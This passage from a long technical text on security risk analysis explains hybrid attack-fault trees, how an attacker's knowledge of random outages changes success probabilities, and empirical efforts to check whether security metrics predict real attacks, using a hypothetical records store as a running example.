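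Critics of counterterrorism spending apply this argument to real budgets. In *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, Schneier quotes one such comparison, in which Americans were nearly a thousand times more likely to die in an accident than to be killed by a terrorist. The comparison uses an annual fatality risk of 1 in 100,000 as the point at which a risk begins to become unacceptable. Deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have had to increase 35-fold to reach it. According to the quoted passage, terrorism outside war zones does too little damage to justify a substantial increase in spending.

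A low attack rate is better evidence against adding protection than for removing it. Attacks may be rare because the existing defenses discourage them, in which case removing the defenses would raise the rate. Saving money by not adding protection against tunnels is safer, provided the organization has never had such protection and nobody has dug a tunnel.

### Choosing between the two

An analyst comparing designs for a single target can usually assume an attempt. If both designs face the same attackers equally often, the attempt rate multiplies both results and cannot change their order. For instance, halving the export filter's pass probability lowers the success probability of route B from 0.002 to 0.001, which halves the expected thefts whether there is one attempt a year or a hundred. The order could change if one design attracted more attempts, but the improved store would need more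 than twice as many to be worse off. The analyst should check for this when one design is much more visible than the other, or when it may divert attackers to something else the organization owns.

The analyst has to estimate attack frequency when comparing different targets or hazards, or when testing a design against an annual limit. If the organization will tolerate one theft in a hundred years, the present store is acceptable only if there are five or fewer attempts a year. For common attacks, such as attempts with stolen passwords, the analyst can start from the organization's own logs and allow for attempts they missed.

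The National Research Council would object to applying this part of the rule to rare attacks by capable groups. It advised the department not to combine terrorism and natural disasters in one indicator of risk, because their uncertainties are so different. It preferred to present the two side by side with separate measures, and was more hopeful about comparing remedies that help with both. More public health staff, for example, would help contain an epidemic whether or not someone had started it deliberately. This is sensible advice for a government department with many missions, but a smaller organization with one budget still has to divide it between protection against thieves and protection against accidents, and it can do so without knowing the attempt rate exactly.

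When a decision depends on both figures, the analyst should report the conditional risk with a range for the frequency, and work out where in that range the decision changes. Suppose the better export filter costs $100,000 a year. It saves 0.001 × $10 million = $10,000 per attempt, so it pays for itself above ten attempts a year. If the analyst estimates from the logs that there are between 20 and 100 attempts a year, the organization should buy the filter, and refining the estimate would be wasted effort. Brown and Cox argue that in research generally, information that cannot change a decision has no value, even if it makes predictions more accurate. If the plausible range runs from 0.1 to 100 attempts, the filter could prevent losses of anywhere from $1,000 to $1 million a year, and the analyst should report that range instead of picking a number within it.

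## Combining random failures and attacks in one tree

The records store's export filter is a mixed leaf because an attacker can disguise a file or exploit an outage. Quantifying it requires a hybrid tree, which includes both random events and events an attacker chooses. Researchers have proposed several versions since 2009, and later ones generally model more ways that failures and attacks can affect each other.

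### Attack trees beneath fault-tree leaves

Fovino, Masera and De Cian proposed the simplest version in 2009. The analyst starts from an ordinary fault tree and finds the leaves that someone could cause on purpose. Each of these leaves becomes the goal of its own attack tree. Kolb and colleagues, who surveyed fourteen methods for analyzing failures and attacks together, report that the original case was a toxic spill at a chemical plant.

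*Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) combines accidental failures and attacks in one tree for a city's drinking water. Most of the causes of bad water in the tree are accidental, such as broken pipes. An earlier fault tree for the network had a leaf that represented only a "threat". The paper replaces that leaf with an attack in which someone phishes for credentials, gains access to the control system and changes the chemicals in the water. The attacker gains access if a privileged user clicks on a malicious link or if an attack with an infected USB stick succeeds.

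In one of Nicoletti and colleagues' example queries, these two options have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.12. A fault tree's OR rule would combine them into 0.155, while an attack tree's would give 0.12. They first calculate the attack's probability in its own tree, then use the result as the probability of a leaf in the fault tree. They can also ask questions that involve both trees, such as whether any attack costing at most 30 units would raise the probability of bad water to 0.12 or more.

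In this construction an attack can cause a failure, but there is no natural way to represent a failure that helps an attack, such as a power cut that a burglar waits for. Kolb and colleagues also point out that causing a failure may be only the start of an attack, since many attackers want something other than the fault tree's top event. Steiner and Liggesmeyer's trees avoid both problems by allowing failures and attack steps to mix anywhere. Existing fault-tree software can still analyze these trees, but only because it treats an attack step like any other leaf.

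### Adding time and order

Boolean-logic driven Markov processes give every leaf a small model of the states it can be in. A component is either working or failed. It fails at rate λ and is repaired at rate μ, so in the long run it is down for a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the time. If the export filter runs for 396 hours on average between crashes and takes 4 hours to restart, it is down 1 percent of the time.

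An attack step is idle, active or successful, and once active it takes a random time to succeed. Triggers connect the leaves, so the export step could stay idle until the attacker has obtained a backup copy. The analyst can then calculate the average time to a successful attack, the probability of success by a given date, and the most likely sequences of events. Kriaa and others applied the method to an oil pipeline in 2014, and later researchers have reused their example.

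Kumar and Stoelinga's attack-fault trees (2017) combine the gates that researchers had added separately to fault trees and attack trees. One of these, the functional dependency gate, makes several components fail as soon as a trigger event occurs, as when a power failure disables both an alarm and the cameras. Attack leaves can have costs, times and levels of damage as well as probabilities. A program analyzes the tree by turning it into a network of automata with clocks and simulating the network many times.

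This flexibility has drawbacks. The automata become very large for big trees. In *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024) objects that the results are defined only by the automata that produce them, so it is hard to tell whether a calculated figure measures the system's vulnerability. The simulations also evaluate one attack strategy at a time and don't search for the best one.

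*Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (André, Lime and colleagues, 2019) keeps the clocks but drops the probabilities. It leaves times and costs as unknowns, and a program finds all the values for which an attack can succeed. A defender could use this to work out how slow or expensive a step must become to stop an attack, but not how likely an accident is to help the attacker.

### The mixed OR gate

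A hybrid tree can have an OR gate that joins a random event to one that an attacker chooses, and neither of the usual rules is reliable there. Suppose the export filter misses a disguised file with probability 0.05 while it is running, and is down 1 percent of the time, when it lets everything through.

The attack-tree rule takes the maximum, 0.05, as though the attacker had to choose between disguising his file and benefiting from an outage. But outages happen whatever he does. The fault-tree rule gives the right answer:

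0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595

Now suppose there is a second disguise that works equally well, but the attacker has time to try only one. The fault-tree rule would count both disguises and give 0.107, although his chance is still 0.0595. The correct calculation includes every random event but only the best of the chosen ones. With r for the probability of the outage and p and q for the disguises, it is

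r + (1 − r) × max(p, q)

This formula assumes that the attacker can't see whether the filter is down. If he can, he may choose differently in each case. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg gives an example of a system with two components, where the attacker succeeds by disabling either one. Each component has a fault with probability 0.5. Attacking a component costs 10 units and works only if it has a fault. If the attacker has only 10 units and must act before seeing the faults, he succeeds with probability 0.5. If he sees the faults first, he fails only when neither component has one, so he succeeds with probability 0.75.

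If the attacker acts without seeing the random events, the analyst averages over those events for each plan and then takes the plan with the best average. If the attacker sees the events first, the analyst finds the best plan for each situation and then averages over the situations. The second result is never lower than the first. The same leaves, gates and probabilities can therefore give two different answers, and the analyst can't choose between them without knowing what the attacker sees.

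### Calculating with what the attacker can see

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method takes this information as input. It covers trees with AND and OR gates in which every leaf is either a random event with a probability or an attack step with a cost. A step always succeeds if the attacker pays for it. To represent an uncertain step, the analyst joins a payment and a random event with an AND gate. For instance, stealing a backup from the records store becomes a payment of $40,000 and an event with probability 0.04 whose outcome the attacker can't see before paying.

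For each attack step, the analyst lists the random events that the attacker can observe before deciding whether to attempt that step. The attacker must have at least as much information at later decisions as at earlier ones. A strategy specifies what the attacker does for every pattern of events he might observe. Even the system with two components has 4⁴ = 256 strategies if he sees the faults first, because there are four possible patterns and four possible responses to each.

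The program avoids checking them all by building a binary decision diagram whose questions follow the order in which the attacker learns things and acts. Such a diagram is a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions mixed with chance. The program works back from the last question, carrying a set of cost and probability pairs:

- At an attack step, it adds the step's cost to the pairs from the "yes" branch and pools them with the pairs from the "no" branch, since the attacker can pick either.
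- At a random event, it combines every pair from one branch with every pair from the other and averages their probabilities, weighted by how likely each branch is. (The paper's main theorem has these two weights the wrong way round, but a lemma in its proof has them right.)

Dropping the pairs that cannot be part of the best trade-off leaves the Pareto front.

Because the attacker's spending now depends on what he observes, "cost" can mean either the most he might spend or the average. The maximum suits an attacker with a fixed budget and one attempt, while the average suits one who attacks many similar systems.

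Route B through the records store shows why this matters. Suppose the attacker gets one look at the filter and then either pays the full $50,000 for route B or goes away. He succeeds with probability 0.04 if the filter is down and 0.002 if it is running. He has four possible plans:

| Plan | Probability of success | Maximum cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attack | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Attack only if the filter is down | 0.0004 | $50,000 | $500 |
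| Attack only if it is running | 0.00198 | $50,000 | $49,500 |
| Always attack | 0.00238 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

If we compare the plans by maximum cost, only the first and last are on the front, and seeing the outage makes no difference. Using average cost instead adds the plan of attacking only during an outage. A gang that looked at thousands of such stores and attacked only those with a filter down would spend $1.25 million per successful theft, compared with $21 million if it attacked them all.

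Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg tested the method on a version of Kumar and Stoelinga's pipeline tree with 50 nodes. The top event is a leak of polluting material, and the attacker's cost is the expected time his steps take. The decision diagram had 66 nodes, and the analysis took 80 milliseconds. Of about two billion possible strategies, only four were on the front for maximum cost:

| Attacker's maximum time | Probability of a leak |
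|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 |
| 346 | 0.004 |
| 541 | 0.0538 |
| 546 | 1 |

The pipeline can leak without any attack, which explains the probability in the first row. Judging by the last two rows, hardly any attacker would stop at 541, since 5 more units of time make a leak certain. This certainty arises only because every step in the model succeeds once the attacker has spent the expected time on it. The time scales may also differ. The failure probabilities cover one year, but the full attack takes about a year and a half if the unit of time is a day, as a 30-day delay in the model suggests.

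The test therefore shows that the method is fast on a tree of this size, but it provides little information about real pipelines. It also could not show how much faster the method is than competing methods, because none of them calculates this front.

### Waiting for an outage

The attacker in the table of four plans gets only one look at the filter. One who can keep looking is much more dangerous. If he can't see outages at all, he passes the filter with probability 0.0595, and route B succeeds with probability

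0.04 × 0.0595 = 0.00238

Both attackers face a filter that works 99 percent of the time, but it doesn't stop the one who sees outages and waits for one. For him, route B succeeds with probability 0.04, about seventeen times as high as for the attacker who doesn't wait, and the only defense left is the protection of the backups.

How long he has to wait depends on how often the filter crashes. With crashes at random every 396 hours of running time, he waits a little over 16 days on average. Suppose he gives up waiting after a certain time and tries a disguised file instead, and that an outage always lasts long enough for him to send the records:

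| Longest he will wait | Route B's probability of success |
|---|---|
| No time | 0.0024 |
| 1 week | 0.015 |
| 30 days | 0.034 |
| 90 days | 0.040 |

The attacker can steal the backup first and then wait for an outage, by which time most of the risk of being caught may have passed. If the outages come from software updates on a published schedule, he doesn't have to watch for them.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method doesn't produce the 0.04 by itself, because it treats each random event as happening once or not at all. The analyst has to add the waiting, for example by replacing the random outage with an attack step called "wait for an outage" and assigning it the time it takes the attacker. Boolean-logic driven Markov processes represent the waiting time more naturally, but the analyst must still specify that the attacker waits.

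Improving the filter's uptime would do little against a patient attacker. Halving the crash rate would lower a blind attacker's chance on route B from 0.00238 to about 0.0022, but a patient attacker would still succeed with probability 0.04, after an average wait of about a month. Blocking all exports whenever the filter is down would work much better, because waiting would no longer help him and his chance would fall to 0.002.

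However, blocking everything would stop legitimate exports for about 88 hours a year. Kolb and colleagues call such a conflict antagonism, and illustrate it with a door that traps people in a fire if locked and lets in burglars if unlocked. A tree with theft as its only top event can't show this disruption, so the organization would need another tree for failures to deliver records on time.

An attacker in a hurry might cause the outage himself. Suppose he can reliably crash the filter by flooding it with traffic for $15,000, another invented figure. With the flood, route A costs $50,000 instead of $35,000 and succeeds with probability 0.01, while route B costs $65,000 and succeeds with probability 0.04. An attacker with $50,000 would choose route A with the flood over route B without it, since both cost the same and route A is four times as likely to work.

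### Hybrid trees with defenses

The survey by Kolb and colleagues describes failure-attack-countermeasure graphs, which date from 2015 and combine fault trees and attack trees with countermeasures against both accidents and attacks. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga were therefore not quite right when they concluded in 2021 that no formalism combining the two trees included defenses. But the 2015 paper contained no analysis of the graphs, so that work still had to be done.

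Soltani and colleagues introduced attack-fault-defense trees in 2024 and applied them to the satellite control service in 2025. These trees have leaves for defenses and an inhibition gate, which stops an event from passing up the tree while a defense is working. A component failure can disable a defense.

Their small example has component failures C1, C2 and C3, attack steps A1 and A2, and defenses D1 and D2. Without the defenses, the system fails if C1 and A1 both occur, or if any two of A1, A2 and C2 do, which gives four minimal cut sets. D2 removes the three that come from the "any two" condition. D1 protects against C1 and A1 together, but only while C3 is working, so it adds C3 to that cut set. With both defenses in place, the only minimal cut set is C1, A1 and C3.

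The records store's export filter fits this pattern, with its outage in place of C3. Route B splits into two minimal cut sets. One pairs a stolen backup with a disguised file, and the other pairs a stolen backup with a filter outage. The second contains only one attack step, which is a useful warning even before anyone estimates a probability.

The satellite study also found a defense that stops an accidental software bug from causing the top event and, together with another defense, stops one of the attacks. Separate fault and attack trees would each have shown only part of its value. The study only lists cut sets and defenses, so the mixed OR gate doesn't cause a problem. Anyone who added probabilities to the tree would have to decide what the attacker can see.

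### Generating the trees automatically

Drawing a large hybrid tree by hand is slow, and the tree goes out of date whenever the software changes. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, present a set of programs called SAFT-GT that does much of the work. Their test system is a drone whose software can reconfigure itself during operation. Building its tree takes five steps:

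1. A safety expert draws a fault tree by hand, for example for the drone crashing into a person, and marks the events that an attacker could cause.
2. The programs record which software components exchange data and which libraries they use.
3. They search a public database for known vulnerabilities in those libraries and turn the matches into attack trees.
4. They attach the attack trees to the marked events, using handmade fragments to fill in the steps between a software flaw and its physical effect.
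5. They convert the result into a fault tree and calculate the average time until the top event.

The drone's control software can then use the result to decide whether to change its configuration.

For the attack leaves, the programs use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public set of estimates of how likely attackers are to exploit each known vulnerability. They convert a score s into a constant rate:

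λ = −ln(1 − s) / 30 days

A score of 0.1 gives an average of 285 days until an attack. The paper describes the score in one place as covering the first 12 months after disclosure, but the formula uses 30 days. If 12 months is correct, every attack rate is about twelve times too high.

A larger problem is that this treats attackers as random events. At an OR gate, ten vulnerabilities with a score of 0.1 together have ten times the rate of one, so the average time falls to 28 days. Fixing one of the ten raises it to 32 days. But if the attacker switches to another of the ten, the fix may gain nothing. The scores also concern exploitation anywhere in the world, so they may be a poor guide to attacks on a particular drone.

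Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that attacks are intentional and adaptive, and advise using the results only to compare configurations of the same system. Limiting the results to comparisons helps if all the rates are too high by the same factor, but not if an attacker's choices would change how the configurations rank. (One sentence in their paper says that a falling average time means a safer system, but they must mean a rising time.)

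One of the evaluation's two parts was a two-hour workshop in which seven researchers watched presentations about the programs but did not use them. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable, and the other six were neutral about its applicability. The researchers knew more about safety than about security, so they may have missed problems with how the approach handles attacks.

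The second part measured running time on a drone system in the laboratory. The largest tree had 1,845 nodes, and the final calculation took less than 4 seconds. A complete run took about 15 minutes, most of it spent searching the database and listing the software libraries. Pekaric and colleagues consider this feasible during operation because many changes require only part of the process. But a reconfiguration requires a complete run, and 15 minutes is a long time for a drone in flight.

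### The shortage of large case studies

Kolb and colleagues found in 2021 that nobody had done a large case study of how accidents and attacks interact, although there were many large studies of each separately. The biggest attack-fault tree in their comparison had 24 gates. They counted the pipeline as medium-sized and realistic, and also made an exception for a study of an electrical grid.

The finding still seems to hold. Soltani and colleagues repeated the complaint in 2025, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's test reused the same pipeline. The satellite tree describes a real company's system, but it is fairly small and has no probabilities. The drone's tree is far larger than any in the 2021 comparison. However, Pekaric and colleagues call models of that size "rather unrealistic", because their text search probably matched some vulnerabilities that don't affect the drone.

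Computing power no longer looks like the main obstacle, at least for trees with simple gates. A convincing study would need a large system whose owner has records of both failures and attacks, including how often attackers exploited a failure they had not caused.

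## Testing whether security numbers predict anything

Validating a method means checking its numbers against outcomes that weren't used to produce them. A program that analyzes a drone's hybrid tree in a few seconds shows only that the method produces a number. If three programs all calculated 0.00248 from the records store's leaf values, they would confirm only the arithmetic. Validating that figure would require counting real attempts and thefts.

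*Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* describes a Turing test of a modeling language for evaluating the security of computer systems, using a model of a real industrial control system. In such a test, judges try to tell a tool's assessments from those of human experts. A tool can pass by making the same mistakes as the experts, so agreement with them does not validate it.

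### Verendel's survey

In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009), Vilhelm Verendel of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden reviewed 90 papers from 1981 to 2008 that try to measure or model security in numbers. He recorded how each paper supported its method:

| Type of support | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Empirical work | 26 |
| Hypothetical example | 42 |
| Simulation | 14 |
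| Theoretical argument | 19 |
| No validation | 16 |

The numbers add up to 117 because some papers offered more than one type of support. Fewer than a third of the papers had any empirical work. *An Investigation About the Absence of Validation on Security Quantification Methods* (Miani, Zarpelão and Mendes, 2015) reports Verendel's finding that the empirical papers tended to show how to apply a method, not whether its numbers represented security. Only the work on modeling vulnerabilities had convincing results. Verendel also found hardly any papers that compared competing methods on the same data.

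Verendel also found that many of the papers assumed that events are independent, that a system's security stays the same over time or between environments, or that an analyst can work out a system's security from its parts. An analyst who multiplies last year's pass probabilities to get next year's risk makes all three assumptions. According to Verendel, many of these assumptions came from other fields, such as reliability theory, and had little empirical support in security.

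He concluded that the validity of most methods was "strikingly unclear". He called the hypothesis weak because researchers had not properly tested it, not because they had shown it to be false. He asked them to compare methods on shared data, collect such data more consistently, and demand better validation.

The survey counts types of support, which is only a rough guide to quality, since one careful experiment can provide better evidence than ten poor ones. It covers only security in operation, not work on writing secure software, and ends in 2008. Verendel did not test the methods himself, so some of the 16 papers without validation may describe methods that work. In his 2010 thesis, *Some Problems in Quantified Security*, he adds that even correct numbers may not lead to good decisions, because people in experiments often handle probabilities and losses irrationally.

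### Is the hypothesis too broad?

Verendel examined the hypothesis that numbers can correctly represent security. In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, Shostack objects that this is too broad to test. He points out that nobody would claim a number can correctly represent a person's health, but doctors measure many useful aspects of it. A measurement can also be useful without being correct. He would prefer a narrower claim, such as that measurement can make the confidentiality of information "less bad".

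Two readers replied to his post. Russell defended the survey, saying that Verendel had addressed attempts to measure security as a whole and had not ruled out narrower measurements. Russell had asked researchers why they didn't test their models. Some said they had used whatever method their field already accepted, and others said they had simplified the model to make the mathematics manageable or had left the testing to someone else. Cormac predicted that a repeat of the survey in 2019 would find many more papers but still no firm conclusion.

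Both sides have a point, as an attack tree illustrates. "The export filter stops at least 90 percent of disguised files" is a narrow claim, as Shostack wants, and an organization can test it in a week. "An attacker gets the records with probability 0.002" is a claim about the whole store. The tree derives the second kind of claim from several of the first kind, so testing every leaf would not test the rules for combining them.

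Later reviews mostly support Cormac's prediction. Miani and colleagues classified 57 papers and found that most tried to measure something broad, such as the security of a whole network or organization, but that researchers attempted validation more often for narrow targets. They also describe a review of 43 works that found no empirical evidence linking the proposed metrics to what they were supposed to measure. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, write that the problem of measuring security "stubbornly remains open". Flater (2018), in *Bad security metrics*, writes that it is generally acknowledged that few metrics predict well enough for how people use them.

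Researchers have had more success with individual components. Pendleton and colleagues think researchers understand password strength fairly well, because they can count the guesses a cracking program needs. But different programs can give very different counts for the same password.

A value measured for one attack may also be wrong for another. Pendleton and colleagues cite a study of 1,001 people in which those aged 18 to 25 were more likely than others to fall for phishing. They also cite a four-month study of 50 laptop users in which age made no significant difference to malware infections. An analyst who used one "careless user" leaf for both attacks would have no good way to choose its value.

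### Students attacking a university network

Intrusion trials at Chalmers in the 1990s were among the stronger experiments in Verendel's survey. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot, which the researchers believed was the first experiment of its kind. They set out to recruit 10 to 15 final-year engineering students who worked with computers in their spare time. The students attacked 22 Unix workstations and a shared file server while other people went on using them. All the attackers had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not to the server. The researchers planted no vulnerabilities because doing so might have made the data unrealistic.

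Bev Littlewood, who later wrote about diversity with Strigini, and his fellow researchers wanted a theory of security like the one for reliability. They decided that time was the wrong variable, because a system that nobody attacks for a year has not shown that it can resist attack. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, and estimating the probability that a system survives a given amount of effort, or the mean effort until the next breach.

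Effort is hard to put into one number because it includes skill and experience as well as time and money. The researchers partly avoided the problem by choosing students with similar expertise. They also noted that an attacker may gain something without a breach, for example by learning how the system works.

In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from such experiments to propose that attackers go through three phases. While they are learning, they seldom succeed. Once they know the standard attacks, breaches become much more frequent. When those attacks run out, they have to invent new ones, and breaches should become rare again.

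During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, like the times between failures of a component with a constant failure rate. Jonsson and Olovsson therefore suggested that traditional reliability methods might apply.

The result is encouraging for analysts who want to model attacks that use well-known tools as random. But the researchers worked out their three phases from the data, so they would need further experiments to validate the model. The students were also legitimate users with no real wish to do harm, and any breach counted as a success. A thief at the records store wants one particular thing, and if the store is well kept, there may be no standard attack that works. He would then be in the innovative phase, where the exponential result does not apply.

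### Attacks on honeypots

Another study in Verendel's survey used honeypots, which are machines that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so nearly every connection to one is an attempted attack. *Empirical Analysis and Statistical Modeling of Attack Processes based on Honeypots*, by Kaâniche, Alata and colleagues, describes a network of 35 platforms in 25 countries, each imitating three computers. They analyzed the 14 platforms that were active for almost the whole study, which recorded 816,476 attacks. They give the study's length as 320 days, although their printed dates are more than 470 days apart.

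The times between attacks did not follow an exponential distribution on any of the five busiest platforms, so the attacks did not form a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant rate. A mixture of an exponential and a Pareto distribution, which allows for more very long gaps, fitted all five well. Military Embedded Systems describes a similar finding for intrusion reports from several organizations, at least some of which clearly violated a Poisson process.

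Attacks from different countries also rose and fell together. Only 1.9 percent of the attacks came from Russia, but a formula using their number alone accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the total from one four-day period to the next. The same worms spreading through many countries could have caused this. The pattern was weaker on individual platforms, where the number of attacks from Russia accounted for 9 to 77 percent of the variation.

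Dependence of this kind affects what an organization can learn from its own history. Suppose the records store faces an average of ten attempts a year. If the attempts are independent, a year with no attempts has a probability of about 0.00005, so it would be strong evidence that the rate had fallen. If the attempts come in campaigns of ten, with an average of one campaign a year, the average is still ten attempts a year, but a year with none has a probability of 0.37 and is weak evidence of a fall.

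The honeypots could not measure pass probabilities. They only imitated services, so no attacker could take control of one, and a firewall blocked any connections they tried to start. Their data therefore cover how often attackers try, not how often they succeed, which is what the student trials measured. This difference is one reason the exponential distribution could fit one data set and not the other.

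### Forecasting which vulnerabilities attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which the drone study used for its attack leaves, is easier to test than most security numbers because each score is the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within a set period. The first version covered the 12 months after disclosure, and current scores cover the next 30 days. After 30 days, anyone with records of attacks can check which vulnerabilities attackers used.

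FIRST, the association of incident response teams that publishes the scores, made such a check on 139,473 vulnerabilities with scores from October 1, 2023. Attackers exploited 3,852 of them that month. FIRST compared fixing everything with a prediction score of at least 0.1 with fixing everything rated 7 or higher on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates severity from 0 to 10:

| Rule | Vulnerabilities to fix | Share of exploited vulnerabilities it covers | Share of fixes that attackers would have exploited |
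|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of at least 7 | 80,024 | 82% | 4% |
| Prediction score of at least 0.1 | 3,735 | 63% | 65% |

The severity rule covers more of the exploited vulnerabilities, but requires more than twenty times as many fixes. An organization that can fix only a few thousand would do much better with the prediction scores. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci had earlier compared severity with records of real attacks. They found that fixing vulnerabilities by severity reduced risk by about 4 percent, no more than picking them at random. Fixing those that criminals had included in ready-made exploit kits reduced it by up to 80 percent.

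FIRST's comparison tests whether the scores separate likely targets from unlikely ones, but not whether they are calibrated. Scores are calibrated if, for example, attackers exploit about 10 percent of the vulnerabilities scored 0.1. An analyst who uses a score as a leaf's probability needs both.

Even a calibrated score would not be a pass probability, because it estimates the chance of exploitation anywhere in the world. Many leaves have no score. For example, no public database estimates how likely a backup operator is to accept a bribe. Still, this is the best evidence here that a security forecast can beat a simple alternative, and it concerns a narrow question with thousands of outcomes a month.

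### Breach and insurance data

Breach reports can test forecasts about whole organizations. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict breaches from signs visible from outside, such as misconfigured servers and spam from an organization's network. When they tested it on incidents not used in training, it flagged about 90 percent of the organizations that had an incident and 10 percent of those that did not.

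Those rates would be less useful in practice than they sound, because most organizations have no reported breach in a given period. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 organizations have one. The program would flag 90 of them and 990 of the others, so only 8 percent of its warnings would be right. A flagged organization would still be eight times as likely as average to have a reported breach. That could be valuable to an insurer, but it would do little to help an organization find which of its layers is weak. The study also depended on reported incidents, so an organization with an undiscovered breach would have counted as safe.

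Insurance claims are another source of data on outcomes. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims and found that hardening systems, for example by switching off unneeded features, had the strongest association with fewer incidents. This does not prove that hardening caused the difference, since organizations that do it may also be more careful in other ways.

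An insurer can check its forecasts as a group even if it can't check them individually. If it expects a claim from 1 percent of 10,000 customers, it should receive about 100, and usually between 80 and 120 if the claims are independent. Receiving 300 would suggest that the forecast was wrong, or that one cause, such as a flaw in widely used software, had affected many customers at once. The records store has no such group, and with ten attempts a year on route B, the tree predicts one theft in 50 years.

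### Tests that come close to attack trees

None of these tests evaluates an attack tree, but the closest ones evaluate related ways of combining vulnerabilities. *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) tested 18 formulas that combine the severity scores of a computer's vulnerabilities into one score. It compared the results with the time that attackers needed for 34 successful attacks in an international cyber defense exercise. Severity scores alone did not predict the time accurately, but formulas that used all the vulnerabilities did better than those that used only the worst.

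This result matters for attack trees because taking the maximum at an OR gate also considers only the attacker's best option. The attackers in the exercise may not have known which vulnerability was worst, or they may have tried several. But severity scores are not success probabilities, and 34 attacks are too few to settle the question. The result is a reason to calculate a tree under both OR rules and see whether the decision changes.

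Sommestad and Sandström, in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, examined a method that resembles attack trees more closely. An attack graph links the vulnerabilities that a scanner finds in a network and predicts which privileges an attacker could gain in several steps. A tester can check a prediction by trying the steps. If it is wrong, either the graph has combined the vulnerabilities incorrectly or the scanner has missed or misreported one, and the test has to distinguish between these errors. An attack tree can likewise be wrong because of errors in its leaves, and the analyst also has to guess about steps that no scanner can find, such as bribery.

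### Fault trees against operating experience

Nuclear engineers have had half a century to compare their fault trees with experience. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American plants have since run for more than 4,500 reactor-years, and one core has partly melted, at Three Mile Island in 1979.

At the study's rate, the expected number of melts in 4,500 reactor-years is 0.225, and the probability of at least one is 20 percent. One melt is therefore not enough to reject the estimate, but it does little to confirm it, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 180,000 to one in 800 per reactor-year.

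Including other countries gives more data, but the result depends on whether melts or accidents are counted. Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, for which the study's rate predicts one melt. Leaving aside some smaller accidents at early reactors, there have been five melts, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If the rate were right and melts were independent, the probability of five or more would be only 0.4 percent. But one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. Counting them as one accident gives a total of three, and the probability of three or more would be 8 percent. The study also analyzed two American reactors, so its rate may not apply to a Soviet one like Chernobyl's.

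Engineers can learn more from the same years of operation by studying precursors, events in which some of the layers failed but the rest prevented an accident. They estimate how likely the remaining layers were to fail too in each precursor, then add up these probabilities. The first such study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published in 1982, estimated the rate of severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 per thousand reactor-years for 1969 to 1979. The industry's reviewers thought this estimate, at least 34 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure for core melts, was far too high. The method needs a model to estimate how close each precursor came to an accident, so it is not a fully independent check.

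The leaves of a fault tree are much easier to check than its top event. Pumps and valves fail often enough that an operator can compare a predicted failure rate with the maintenance log every year. Core melts are too rare for this comparison, and engineers improve plants after each accident, so the earlier analysis no longer quite describes them. Analysts have the same difficulty with rare top events in attack trees.

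### A test procedure for the records store

An organization need not wait decades for thefts to test its tree. It can hire testers to attack the records store and compare the results with forecasts it made beforehand:

1. The analyst writes down a pass probability for each layer, given that the testers have beaten the earlier ones, and the hours he expects them to spend on each route. He also defines what counts as an attempt and a success.
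2. Someone outside the project keeps the forecasts, so that the analyst can't change them and the testers don't see them.
3. The first team attacks, and an observer records every attempt, including the failures.
4. The analyst scores the forecasts and compares the predicted ranking of the routes with the results.
5. He lists any success that used a route missing from the tree.
6. A second team repeats the exercise with the same instructions, before anyone repairs the weaknesses that the first team found.

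A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst gives the login check a pass probability of 0.1, another gives it 0.3, and 2 out of 20 attempts succeed. Their scores are

(2 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1²)/20 = 0.09

(2 × 0.7² + 18 × 0.3²)/20 = 0.13

so the first analyst did better. With 5 successes the scores would be 0.21 and 0.19, and the second would have done better. The attempts should use different methods, because a team that finds a bypass can repeat it until the count of successes means nothing.

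Scoring a whole route is harder because success is so rare. Suppose the testers made 100 independent attempts on route B and all failed. The probability of that result is 0.82 if each attempt has a 0.002 chance of success, but only 0.13 if the chance is 0.02, so it is fairly good evidence against a forecast of 0.02. If the chance is 0.0005, the probability is 0.95, so the test could hardly distinguish 0.0005 from 0.002. An exercise can show that a tree is much too optimistic, but it can't confirm a very small probability.

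The predicted ranking of the routes raises the same problem. According to the tree, route B is four times as likely to succeed as route A, but the organization would need 4,000 attempts on each route to expect ten thefts in total. It can test the ranking by cost with far fewer attempts, because testers spend hours on each one whether or not they succeed. Route A is cheaper according to the tree. If both teams need weeks to get through the login and authorization checks but only an afternoon to obtain a backup, that ranking is probably wrong.

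If the first team succeeds by a route missing from the tree, such as photographing a screen, the analyst could not have predicted it by changing the leaf values. He has to redraw the tree and make new forecasts before the second team starts. He should also keep the old forecasts and score both sets against the second team's results, to see whether the first exercise taught him anything that applies to other attackers.

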